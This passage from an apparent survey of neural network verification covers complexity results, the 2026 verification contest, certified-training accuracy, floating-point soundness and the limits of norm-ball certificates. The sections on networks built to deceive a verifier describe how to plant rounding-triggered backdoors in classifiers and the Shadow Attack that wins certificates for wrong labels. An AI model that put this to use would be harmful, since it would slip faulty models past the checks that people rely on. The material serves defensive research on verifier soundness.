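Because verification is NP-complete, no verifier can be fast on every network if P ≠ NP, as is commonly believed. But this doesn't determine how long any particular network takes to verify. The 2026 contest included 100 networks that encode random formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues found that the solver could ignore or discard many of the ReLUs, which made the search at least ten times smaller.

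One hopeful explanation for such successes is that the hard cases depend on exact coincidences among the weights, which a trained network is unlikely to have. A precedent is the simplex method for linear programs, which is very slow on some contrived problems but becomes fast on average when a little random noise is added to the numbers. If verification behaved the same way, hard networks would be rare.

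In July 2026, Soltanalian proved that adding random noise to a network's weights does not, in general, make exact verification fast. In the proof, an opponent chooses any network, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ changes every weight and constant, and the resulting values are rounded. The verifier must then give an exact answer for the noisy network. Under the standard assumption that randomized algorithms cannot solve NP-complete problems quickly, no sound and complete verifier can keep its average running time below a fixed power of the problem's size for every starting network. This holds for σ = 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005), even when the network has only one hidden layer and each hidden unit has at most three inputs.

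The proof uses Håstad's formulas, in which either all m clauses can hold or at least a tenth must fail. Measured in clauses, the largest output is either m or at most 0.9m, so a threshold of 0.95m leaves a gap of at least 0.05m on each side. The total effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but at this σ it is nearly always smaller than the gap. The probability that the noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is below 0.04% for the formulas in the proof. A fast verifier for noisy networks would therefore still solve the original problem.

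The amount of noise the guarantee can tolerate depends on the size of the gap. In a numerical check, Soltanalian joined up to 128 blocks of clauses and measured this tolerance. With an unavoidable failure in every block, the tolerable noise stayed close to 0.0011. With a failure in only one block, it fell below 0.00001 as the network grew. Noise can thus destroy some hard cases, but not all.

The theorem concerns the worst starting network, and Soltanalian stresses that it does not predict running times for networks trained on real data. The noise is small compared with the weights and does not change the input set or the threshold. Fast algorithms are still possible for networks with few inputs, few unstable units, special architectures or large margins produced by training, and practical verifiers depend on these exceptions.

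### What the triangle loses

Verifiers that relax each ReLU separately avoid the exponential search, but the convex relaxation barrier, which Salman and colleagues described in 2019, limits how tight their bounds can be.

The barrier exists because a convex set contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. If a ReLU's incoming sum ranges from −1 to 1, its graph of output against sum includes the points (−1, 0) and (1, 1). Any convex set that contains both also contains their midpoint, (0, ½), although the ReLU's output at 0 is 0. The triangle contains only weighted averages of points on the graph, so it is the smallest convex set that contains the graph. Points such as (0, ½) that the ReLU cannot produce widen the ranges in the next layer, which makes its triangles larger.

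Methods that describe several units jointly, such as k-ReLU and PRIMA, recover some of the precision lost by the triangle relaxation. According to *Theoretical Barriers in Neural Network Verification*, the computation they need grows exponentially with group size, so the groups have to stay small. Branching can recover all of the lost precision but may need exponentially many splits.

The results that Ladner and colleagues report for 2026 show that the barrier has almost no effect on some networks but decides the outcome on others. SuperSimple, which relaxes each unit separately and never splits, proved 120 properties on a set of malware classifiers, only one fewer than α,β-CROWN. On ACAS Xu it proved 54, while α,β-CROWN proved 139. On the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets, which consist of small colour photographs, it proved none, while α,β-CROWN proved 266. That last comparison exaggerates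 the difference, because the designers had removed the images that plain CROWN could verify.

### The 2026 competition

The contest has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools on 25 sets of problems, with α,β-CROWN first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. The 2026 contest had 13 tools, 30 sets and 3,618 problems on 553 networks. Its main track consisted of the 24 sets that at least half the participants voted for, and the other six formed an extended track. All tools ran on rented machines of equal cost, and whoever proposed a set also chose its time limits.

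The best tool on each set of problems received 100 points and the others a proportional share, so the maximum in the main track was 2,400. α,β-CROWN scored 2,344.0. Vibecheck, a newcomer that its developers wrote with an AI coding assistant, came close with 2,278.6, followed by PyRAT with 1,813.6 and NeuralSAT with 1,725.5. In the extended track, α,β-CROWN received full marks for all 245 problems. It settled 94% of the problems across both tracks.

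Of the 209 problems that α,β-CROWN left unsolved, 190 come from just five sets, all of them image classifiers. The table shows four of these sets and some easier ones. Its time limits are averages per problem.

| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 10 min | 20 | 12 | 0 |
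| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 30 s | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
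| Traffic signs, sign function | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 8 min | 0 | 36 | 9 |

"Open" means only that α,β-CROWN had no accepted answer within the time limit, and some of these limits are short. But no tool proved any property of the traffic-sign classifiers, even though a verifier can in principle split the sign function into two cases.

### Why a huge network can be easier than a tiny one

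VGG16 has almost 2,000 times as many parameters as either of the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the verifier had twelve times as long for each VGG16 problem and the transformer set excluded images that were easy to verify or attack. But there are also good reasons not to measure a network's size by its parameters.

The parameters mainly determine how long one pass of bound propagation takes. The number of passes depends on how many units are unstable. In the first layer this is easy to calculate. If each changeable input may move by up to ε, a unit's sum lies within r of its value for the original image, where

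r = ε × (the sum of |w| over the changeable inputs),

and w stands for the unit's weights. The unit is unstable only if its original sum is closer to zero than r. Suppose every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 1/255. If all 3,072 values of a small image can change, r is about 0.12. If only one value can change, r is about 0.00004, and hardly any unit will be unstable. Doubling ε doubles r in both cases.

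The VGG16 problems range from changing a single pixel to changing the whole image, so in some of them very few inputs can change. The lattice networks in the table have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so a verifier can split the input space into small pieces. Another set in the contest deliberately changes the number of unstable units using ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network to compute the same function with fewer stable units. The rewritten problems are harder, and tools had three times as long to solve them.

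The type of operation also affects how hard a network is to verify. A transformer multiplies values that both depend on the input, and it uses softmax to turn scores into weights. Splitting a ReLU at zero leaves two exactly linear pieces, but products and softmax stay curved however finely they are split, so their bounds become exact only as the pieces shrink toward zero size. The transformers in the contest were simplified to help the verifiers. They have two or three layers and three attention heads, and label only about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. The standard base-size vision transformer, by comparison, has about 86 million parameters.

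The tool ACT reported all 200 transformer properties as proved, while α,β-CROWN proved 123, with ε at 1/255. ACT's result needs caution because the set's designers had removed the images for which a strong attack found a counterexample, so a false "proved" would probably go unnoticed. Ladner and colleagues refer readers elsewhere for tests of soundness. ACT also received ten penalties on other sets.

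### How much accuracy a proof costs

Training a network to be easier to verify usually makes it less accurate. The fifth difficult set in the contest comes from six image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen trained with recent methods, which combine the loss on attacked images with the pessimistic loss from interval bounds. The combined loss can be closer to the true worst case than either loss alone, but unlike the interval loss, it is not a guaranteed upper bound.

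α,β-CROWN then checked 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 ran out of time. On a single machine, these alone would take almost 35 days and produce no answer.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, obtained similar accuracies with a different loss. They trained a "teacher" network to resist attacks. A "student" network then learned to give the teacher's answers even on attacked images, while interval bounds kept its robustness provable. Their comparison also includes SortNet, a 2022 architecture that guarantees a Lipschitz constant of 1 under the ℓ∞ norm. In the table, "ordinary" means accuracy on unaltered images.

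| Images and ε (ℓ∞) | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Contest, standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Contest, wide | 85.37% | 60.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Melis and colleagues | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Contest, standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Melis and colleagues | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |
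| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Contest, wide | 41.89% | 28.35% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Melis and colleagues | 40.06% | 28.19% |

A network that is provably robust at 8/255 misclassifies more than 40% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, even though the task has only ten labels. Ordinary training reaches about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the best large pretrained models have exceeded 99% for years.

Certified accuracies on ImageNet's much larger images come mainly from randomized smoothing. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues used it to certify 49% of test images against changes with an ℓ2 length below 0.5. This figure isn't comparable with those in the table because it is for an ℓ2 radius.

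### Is the loss inherent?

At 2/255, part of the loss could come from bounds that are too loose to recognise a robust network. The wide contest network has a lower certified accuracy than the narrower one, but 14.33% of its checks timed out, compared with 6.58% for the narrower network. If all the images whose checks timed out were robust, the wide network's certified accuracy would be almost 75%. Nobody knows which of the two networks is more robust.

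At ε = 8/255, the limits of the final check explain very little of the low certified accuracy. Only 1.34% of the checks on the standard-width network timed out. The student network that Melis and colleagues trained for this ε withstood AutoAttack on 36.69% of images, and the verifier proved it robust on 35.84%, so even a perfect verifier could add less than one percentage point.

Most of the accuracy loss at 8/255 must therefore arise during training. The teacher for this setting had an ordinary accuracy of 73.55%, about 20 points below what ordinary training achieves, because it was trained to resist attacks, though without any proof of robustness. Making the student provable lowered accuracy by another 20 points. The teacher withstood AutoAttack on 41.99% of images, but the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images it tried, with 1,000 seconds for each. Ten images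 are a small sample, and the teacher may well be robust on many others. Still, a network can evidently be hard to attack and almost impossible to certify, which suggests that much of the student's additional loss comes from the demand for provability.

*Theoretical Barriers in Neural Network Verification* calls the trade-off between accuracy and robustness a mathematical fact, but says the debate continues. The trade-off would be unavoidable if images with different labels lay so close together that their ε-balls overlapped, because no classifier can give the same input two labels. But people still recognise photographs after changes of 8/255, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust probably exists, though training may fail to find it. The guide also argues that learning a robust classifier takes more data, and that the amount grows with the number of inputs.

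Progress at 2/255 is also evidence against a fixed trade-off between ordinary and certified accuracy. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, training with interval bounds alone gives an ordinary accuracy of 67.49% and a certified accuracy of 55.99%. Newer methods raised both figures by roughly ten points or more, so a good part of the earlier loss of accuracy came from the training method. At 8/255, the best ReLU network in their comparison improves on interval training by only 0.56 points of certified accuracy. SortNet beats that network by more than four points, so this plateau isn't a limit for all architectures.

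## Does a proof about the mathematical network hold for the program that runs?

A proof about the mathematical network holds for the running program only if rounding cannot change the answer. For ordinarily trained networks in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding errors are so small that they seldom matter. But someone can deliberately design a network so that the program behaves quite differently from the function a verifier has proved safe. Some verifiers have also reported false proofs because of their own rounding errors or coding mistakes.

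### Precision and order

Computers usually store real numbers in floating point, as a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent. Single precision (32 bits), the usual default for neural networks, keeps 24 digits, and double precision (64 bits) keeps 53. Between 2²⁴ (16,777,216) and 2²⁵, single precision can represent only even whole numbers. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 is halfway between two of them, and the standard rule rounds it to 2²⁴. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is therefore 0, while in double precision it is 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 is 1 in both formats.

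Rounding can break properties that look obvious. Some networks replace sigmoid (S-shaped) functions with SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), which takes less computation. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never falls as x rises. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* shows that the single-precision version can fall: an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.000003 gives 0.93749994.

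A verifier can account for its own rounding by rounding each lower bound down and each upper bound up, so that the exact result always lies between them. Szász and colleagues call such a verifier theoretically sound. A practically sound verifier must instead bound every output that the deployed program can produce. Suppose a verifier adds 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ from left to right in single precision. Every step is exact, so its lower and upper bounds are both 2²⁴ + 2. A program that adds the same numbers starting with 2²⁴ rounds away each 1 and outputs 2²⁴, which is outside those bounds.

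Szász and colleagues proved that interval bounds cover the program's output if the verifier adds the numbers in the same order and at the same precision as the program. If the order is unknown or varies, the verifier has to find the order that gives the most extreme result. Adding the largest numbers first does not always produce that result, and the team suspects that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

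### Networks built to deceive a verifier

Szász and colleagues used these differences to build backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker can trigger. Their detector neuron adds constants such as 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴, so its output depends on the numerical environment and not on the image. A few more units use this output to shift the network's scores by one place, so each label gets its neighbour's score.

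The team added detectors to a network that classifies handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset. One version labels 98.11% of the test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another does the reverse. In three more versions, Order1, Order2 and Order3, the order of addition triggers the backdoor. On a graphics processor running the PyTorch library, Order1 had an accuracy of 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten, because the batch size changed the order of the additions.

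The team then asked ten verifier configurations, including several versions of β-CROWN, to check 100 images on each kind of network.

| Backdoor | Test environments that set it off | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 of 2 | 10 of 10 |
| Order1 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order2 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order3 | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

All ten missed the Precision and Order3 backdoors and reported 94 to 97 of the 100 images as robust. Order3 adds 512 ones, then a huge number, then the negative of that number. Adding from left to right gives 512, but if the huge number comes first, the ones are lost to rounding and the result is 0. None of the tested environments used such an order, so missing this backdoor would have done no harm there. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should find it anyway, because it is very hard to list every order that a complex environment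 might use.

The Precision backdoor is more serious because running the network in the wrong format is enough to trigger it. The results from nine of the ten configurations were still correct for the mathematical function. In exact arithmetic the detector outputs 1, and the networks given to these nine configurations treat 1 as normal. The tenth, a 32-bit version of β-CROWN, received a network in which 1 triggers the backdoor, so its proofs were false even for the mathematical function. According to Szász and colleagues, its implementation ignores rounding errors.

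An earlier attack exploited numerical errors inside the verifier, whereas the newer backdoors work even if the verifier calculates perfectly. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built a backdoored network that caused such errors in the optimisation solvers that some verifiers call. When Szász and colleagues repeated this attack, three verifier configurations that rely on optimisation missed the backdoor, while the five tested configurations based on bound propagation found it.

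Szász and colleagues admit that their backdoors are "quite obvious to detect", because the weights are enormous and the detectors ignore the input. They suggest that an attacker could spread the large weights over several layers, or make the backdoor work only when a certain pixel is bright enough.

### Honestly trained networks

Rounding can also invalidate proofs about networks that nobody has tampered with, but so far only for specially chosen inputs. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, trained robust classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and checked them with the mixed-integer verifier that Tjeng and colleagues had developed. They constructed their counterexamples in three steps:

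1. Dim a test image until the verifier can only just prove it robust, so that reducing the brightness factor by another 0.0000001 would make the proof fail.
2. Use the verifier to find the altered image within the allowed distance whose margin is closest to zero.
3. Add random changes of at most 0.0000002 to its pixel values until rounding pushes the margin below zero.

Jia and Rinard tested 64 images with five common ways of computing the network's layers and found false proofs in 82 of the 320 cases. The Winograd method, the fastest way of computing convolutions, has larger rounding errors and accounted for 32 of the false proofs. CROWN could not prove any of the dimmed MNIST images robust, so it produced no false proofs for them. Its looser bounds left a safety margin that the exact method lacked.

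In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested whether such a margin is enough for unmodified test images. The certifier relies on a global Lipschitz constant. Its calculations are exact and its core has a machine-checked proof, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the network. Murray took ordinarily trained networks for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10, attacked every certified test image at the usual ℓ2 radii of 0.141 to 0.3, and refuted none of the certificates.

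Murray did find counterexamples by moving images close to the boundary between two labels, but only for radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. To refute a certificate, the rounding errors must exceed both the margin left over after the check and the amount by which the Lipschitz constant overestimates the network's sensitivity. In single precision, they are rarely close to large enough. In half precision, which uses 16 bits, the radii rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009. Murray searched at the usual radii only in single precision, so the reassuring result there does not extend to the shorter formats that many accelerators use.

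Murray then changed the networks without changing their certificates. The change to the MNIST network added 1,000,000 to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracted the effect again in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two steps almost cancel. In single precision, numbers just below 2²⁰ are 0.0625 apart, so adding 1,000,000 to 3.2 and subtracting it again gives 3.1875. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but the attack now refuted 24 of these certificates. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates for Fashion MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10 (7.9% of the certified images). An attack can miss counterexamples, so the true numbers may be higher.

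The risk therefore depends on who supplies the network. A team that trains its own network and runs it in single precision has little reason to worry about rounding, except for inputs almost exactly at the edge of what the verifier can prove. The risk is much greater for a company that uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a stranger's network. Jia and Rinard warn that proving robustness for a slightly larger ε than necessary, e.g. 0.1 when the claim is for 0.09999, gives no guarantee, because whoever designs the network can also enlarge its rounding errors.

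### Mistakes in the verifiers

Verifiers also make errors unrelated to the network's arithmetic. These are hard to notice because the correct answer to a difficult verification problem is usually unknown. In the 2023 contest, Marabou reported every property in a set of vision transformer problems as proved. No other tool could refute any of them, and the results turned out only later to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

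The counterexamples that Zhou and colleagues hid in test problems reveal such errors, because any "proved" result on those problems is wrong. Besides the averaging-layer fault in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, they exposed errors in the 2023 version of Marabou. It reported 90% of the planted cases as proved on one small transformer, and 100% on another and on a network that uses the smooth function tanh. Marabou's developers suspect its connection to the solver Gurobi, but the exact cause remains unknown. The 2024 version made no such errors, though it no longer supported transformers.

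Kaulen and colleagues report that the 2025 contest adopted a set of problems of this kind, all of which have counterexamples. Passing it is useful evidence that a verifier is sound, but doesn't prove it, because a few small networks test only part of the verifier's code.

Even a counterexample can be disputed. To allow for rounding, earlier contests accepted counterexamples that violated the specification's limits by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that this tolerance changes the problem. If the allowed inputs run from 0 to 1 and the network fails only at 1.00001, one tool can correctly prove the property while another earns points for reporting 1.00001 as a counterexample.

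In 2026 the organisers therefore required the input to lie exactly within its limits. They ran the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime, and checked the output. If the output violated the property with no tolerance applied, the refutation stood and any tool that had answered "proved" lost points. If the output violated the property only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the input still got full marks, but the others lost no points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample very close to the boundary may still pass or fail depending on how the software computes the network. Using one fixed version makes the contest's decisions repeatable, but it doesn't settle which answer is right for other implementations.

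### Proofs that a smaller program can check

A modern verifier is too large and complicated for anyone to prove all of its code correct, so it helps if a simpler program can check its proofs. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced such proofs for the verifier Marabou. Each proof contains a tree that records how the verifier split the problem into cases, and a list of multipliers for each final case. For each of these cases, the checker multiplies the network's equations by the multipliers, adds them up and confirms that the resulting equation cannot hold.

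The earlier function h(x) = ReLU(x) − ½ReLU(2x) gives a small example. To prove that h never falls to −0.1 or below, the verifier assumes that it does and looks for a contradiction. When x is at least 0, the equations are

h − a₁ + ½a₂ = 0, a₁ − x = 0, a₂ − 2x = 0.

With the multipliers 1, 1 and −½, everything except h cancels, leaving h = 0, which contradicts the assumption. The case x ≤ 0 works the same way, with a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 0 as the last two equations. Finding the multipliers can take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. If rounding has led the verifier to a false conclusion, the check fails and the user gets a warning. The property may still be true after a warning, because a flawed proof can reach a true conclusion.

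The checker has to be trustworthy too. Cordeiro and colleagues note that Marabou's built-in checker itself uses floating-point arithmetic. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues replaced it with one that uses exact arithmetic, and gave a machine-checked proof of the central step, which combines equations. On 90 proofs about a robot navigation network, the built-in checker took about 0.05 seconds per proof and the new one about 106 seconds, or roughly 2,000 times as long. Desmartin and colleagues think that better data structures could close much of this gap. They separately proved that the case splits and the rules for tightening bounds are valid, but have not yet combined these results into a proof of the whole checker.

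Proof size is another obstacle, because Marabou records every bound it derives, even those it never uses. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, trace each contradiction back to the bounds it depends on and delete the rest. Their best method shrank proofs by 37% to 82% on average, depending on the benchmark, and cut checking time by 30% to 88%. It added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

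Other projects prove parts of the verifier itself. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) presents a tool to check whether a verifier's bounding rules are valid for every network up to a chosen size. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) covers the part of the VERAPAK verifier that divides up the input set. It proves that a model of this part terminates and is correct, then uses automatically generated tests to compare the running Python code with the model. *TorchLean* (2026) uses Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to define each network once for both running and verifying it, which removes the risk that the verifier receives a faulty translation of the network.

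Checking proofs protects against a faulty verifier, but even an exact checker, such as the one by Desmartin and colleagues, checks a statement about the mathematical network rather than the program that runs. The certifier that Murray fooled was also exact, and its core had been proven correct.

### Extending the proof to the program

The most direct remedy is to fix the order of every operation and have the verifier follow it. Szász and colleagues consider this a great advantage, but the verifier needs every detail of the deployment, including its precision and rounding rules. The user also has less freedom to change the hardware, batch size or software library after the proof. Jia and Rinard recommend stating which implementations a verifier's results cover, because a faster convolution method or a shorter number format can invalidate those results.

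A verifier can also calculate how far rounding could move the scores and require a larger margin. Murray's new certifier does this for every input in the ball, takes milliseconds per image, and rejected all the false certificates from the earlier experiments. It lowered certified accuracy from 95.40% to 95.17% on MNIST and from 35.95% to 16.96% on CIFAR-10, although using measurements from a double-precision run of the network raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.52%. Certified accuracy for an older tool, ERAN, fell from 41.26% to 3.00% on CIFAR-10, even though Murray counted only part of its rounding error. In half precision, neither tool could certify anything. Murray's theory assumes standard rounding and does not yet cover fused hardware operations or other chip-specific routines.

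Fixed-point arithmetic avoids the problem by storing every number as a whole multiple of a fixed step, so additions give the same result in any order as long as no number grows too large to store. Jia and Rinard describe a similar solution for ordinary hardware. If weights and activations are restricted so that every exact result is a multiple of 0.01, and the rounding error always stays below 0.005, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result. This requires deploying a coarser network, and researchers know less about training such networks to be robust.

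The most complete approach is to verify the program's code, including its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested eight general software verifiers on 912 small C programs with known answers, ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time, and giving them the code of the mathematical functions barely helped. Most of the tools improved greatly between 2023 and 2024, after an earlier version of this benchmark was released, but they have improved less since the larger version appeared in late 2025.

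## Do certified perturbation sets cover what real attackers do?

Certified perturbation sets leave out most of what real attackers do. A robustness certificate covers inputs within a chosen distance of the original, but an attacker can obscure a road sign, reword an email or keep submitting ordinary images until one gets the wrong label. The sets also include some changes that alter the correct label, and a network that keeps its answer after such a change is wrong. Certificates are most useful when the set matches a known source of error, or when other safeguards handle inputs outside it.

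### Why researchers chose norm balls

A change to an image is a successful attack only if the correct label stays the same. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog doesn't count, because the label should change. Nobody can define mathematically which changes preserve an image's meaning, so researchers used distance as a substitute and assumed that any image close enough to a labelled photograph has the same label. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) explains that this let researchers score networks automatically on inputs outside the test set. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote that paper, had helped introduce the measure a few years earlier as a toy problem, hoping that its solution would carry over to harder ones.

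By 2018, more than fifty papers on defences had used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image and may change it by at most ε. In *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe resistance to such changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

For small colour images, the usual perturbation limit is ε = 8/255 under the ℓ∞ norm. Each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can change by up to eight brightness steps, about 3% of the full range. This limit allows an attacker to brighten the whole image by eight steps, but not to turn a single black pixel white.

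### Harmless changes outside the ball

Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel makes almost no difference to a person, but where black meets white it can change a pixel's value by 255 steps, 32 times the limit. Gilmer and colleagues point out that for most images such a shift is a large change under any of the usual norms. Rotations, stickers and changes of lighting can also far exceed the limit, and Li and colleagues note that a real attacker may well prefer them to imperceptible noise. Verifiers can handle some of these changes with richer perturbation sets.

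Gilmer and colleagues tested how far robustness inside the ball extends beyond it. They took a digit classifier that had withstood all published attacks within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.3, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then changed only background pixels more than two pixels from the digit's strokes, allowing changes of any size. The digits remained legible, but accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, drawing a line across the image at a random angle, required no knowledge of the network and typically caused an error within about six tries.

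An attacker can also leave the certified set by switching to another norm. Cullen and colleagues give a formula for how much of one norm's ball another norm's certificate covers. An ℓ∞ certificate for 8/255 covers all ℓ2 changes only up to a length of 8/255, or about 0.03, because a longer change could fall entirely on one value. An ℓ2 certificate with a radius of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image covers all ℓ∞ changes only up to 0.5/√3,072, or about 0.009, which is little more than two brightness steps.

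### Changes inside the ball that alter the true label

An ordinary adversarial example changes a network's answer without changing the input's meaning. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies the reverse, called invariance-based adversarial examples, in which the meaning changes but the network's answer stays the same.

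The experiment used MNIST digits and ℓ∞ limits of 0.3 and 0.4. Both limits allow large changes, since at 0.5 an attacker can turn any image a uniform grey. For each of 100 digits, a program searched for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and used that image to alter the original as far as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit.

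| How the team altered the digit | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| By program | 21% successful | 37% successful |
| By hand | 26% successful | 88% successful |

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network proven to be at least 87% accurate on the MNIST test set under any change of up to 0.4. The network gave the original label to 96% of the program's 100 images at this limit, including the unsuccessful ones. It agreed with the people on only 63% of those images and on 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the network would keep the original label even on images that people would label differently.

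Training for robustness made this problem worse. When people gave a new label to an image altered by 0.3, an undefended network agreed with them 33% of the time, while a network trained to resist attacks of that size never did. Such networks can still do well on the test set because MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so digits like the altered ones hardly ever occur there. A network can therefore rely on features that people would not use. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, and changes of 0.4 do not remove it.

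Choosing a better ε does not solve the problem in general. In one ImageNet photograph, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of 19, and random noise of the same size is almost invisible. Any ball large enough to include all such noise also includes the pineapple. A smaller ball can exclude the pineapple, but it also leaves out harmless changes.

Tramèr and colleagues also proved that finding a distance that always agrees with human labels is as hard as classifying the images perfectly. Under such a distance, every image would be closer to all images with its own label than to any image with another label. A program could then classify every image without a neural network, by comparing it with one labelled example of each class and choosing the label of the nearest.

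The same thing can happen at 8/255, a far smaller limit than those in the MNIST experiment. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network that withstood AutoAttack on 73.71% of the test images. They showed the 2,629 attacked images that fooled it to three people and GPT-4. An image was judged to still fit its label if two of the four gave that label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this test, 727 images no longer fitted their labels. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

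Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would label about 90% of the attacked images correctly, assuming that they would recognise every image that the network got right. This figure is rough because the three people were members of the research team. AutoAttack is also designed to fool networks rather than people, so the balls may contain other images that would confuse people more. A certified accuracy of 100% at 8/255 is therefore not a sensible goal. Still, invalid images are probably only a small part of why certified accuracies are so low. This network classified almost 74% of images correctly under attack, while the best certified accuracy at 8/255 on Li and colleagues' leaderboard, which covers results up to February 2022, was about 40%.

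### Certificates for wrong answers

An attacker who moves an image outside the certified ball can even obtain a certificate for the wrong label. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) showed this in *Breaking certified defenses* with the Shadow Attack. It puts no fixed limit on the size of the change, but penalises three things people tend to notice: a shift in the overall colour, abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, and unequal changes to red, green and blue. The resulting change is a smooth pattern of lighter and darker areas.

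Against randomized smoothing, the attack adjusts this pattern until the base classifier gives a chosen wrong label to most of 400 noisy copies of the image. Smoothing certifies a larger radius when more of the copies get the same label, even if that label is wrong. On CIFAR-10, the wrongly labelled images had a larger average radius than unaltered ones at all four noise levels tested. At σ = 0.5, the averages were 0.65 and 0.47. The attack was less effective on ImageNet, where the average radius at the same noise level was 0.38 for attacked images and 0.61 for unaltered ones. To save computation, Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten wrong labels per ImageNet image.

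They also attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained with interval bounds for ε = 8/255. The larger networks certified a wrong label for about 33% of the attacked images, while they certified the right label for only about 29% of unaltered images.

Ghiasi and colleagues stress that these certificates are technically correct. Each guarantees that the label stays the same within a ball around the attacked image, and the original photograph lies outside that ball.

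Cullen and colleagues generalise this point. A certificate is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest change of class, although papers often describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If the current label is wrong, the nearest change may be to the right one. We therefore cannot tell from a certificate alone whether the label is correct or whether someone has tampered with the input.

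In the extreme case, a classifier ignores its input and returns "cat" with probability 0.75 for every image. With two labels and σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula gives every image a radius of 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.75), or about 0.34. All the certificates are valid because the majority answer never changes, but they are useless for recognising cats.

Researchers avoid this problem in their tests by reporting certified accuracy, the share of test images whose predicted label is both certified and correct. A classifier that always returned "cat" would have a certified accuracy of 10% on CIFAR-10, where a tenth of the images are cats. But calculating certified accuracy requires the correct labels, which users don't have for the new inputs they want to classify. Cullen and colleagues' objection is therefore strongest when someone treats a certificate on a new input as evidence that the answer is right.

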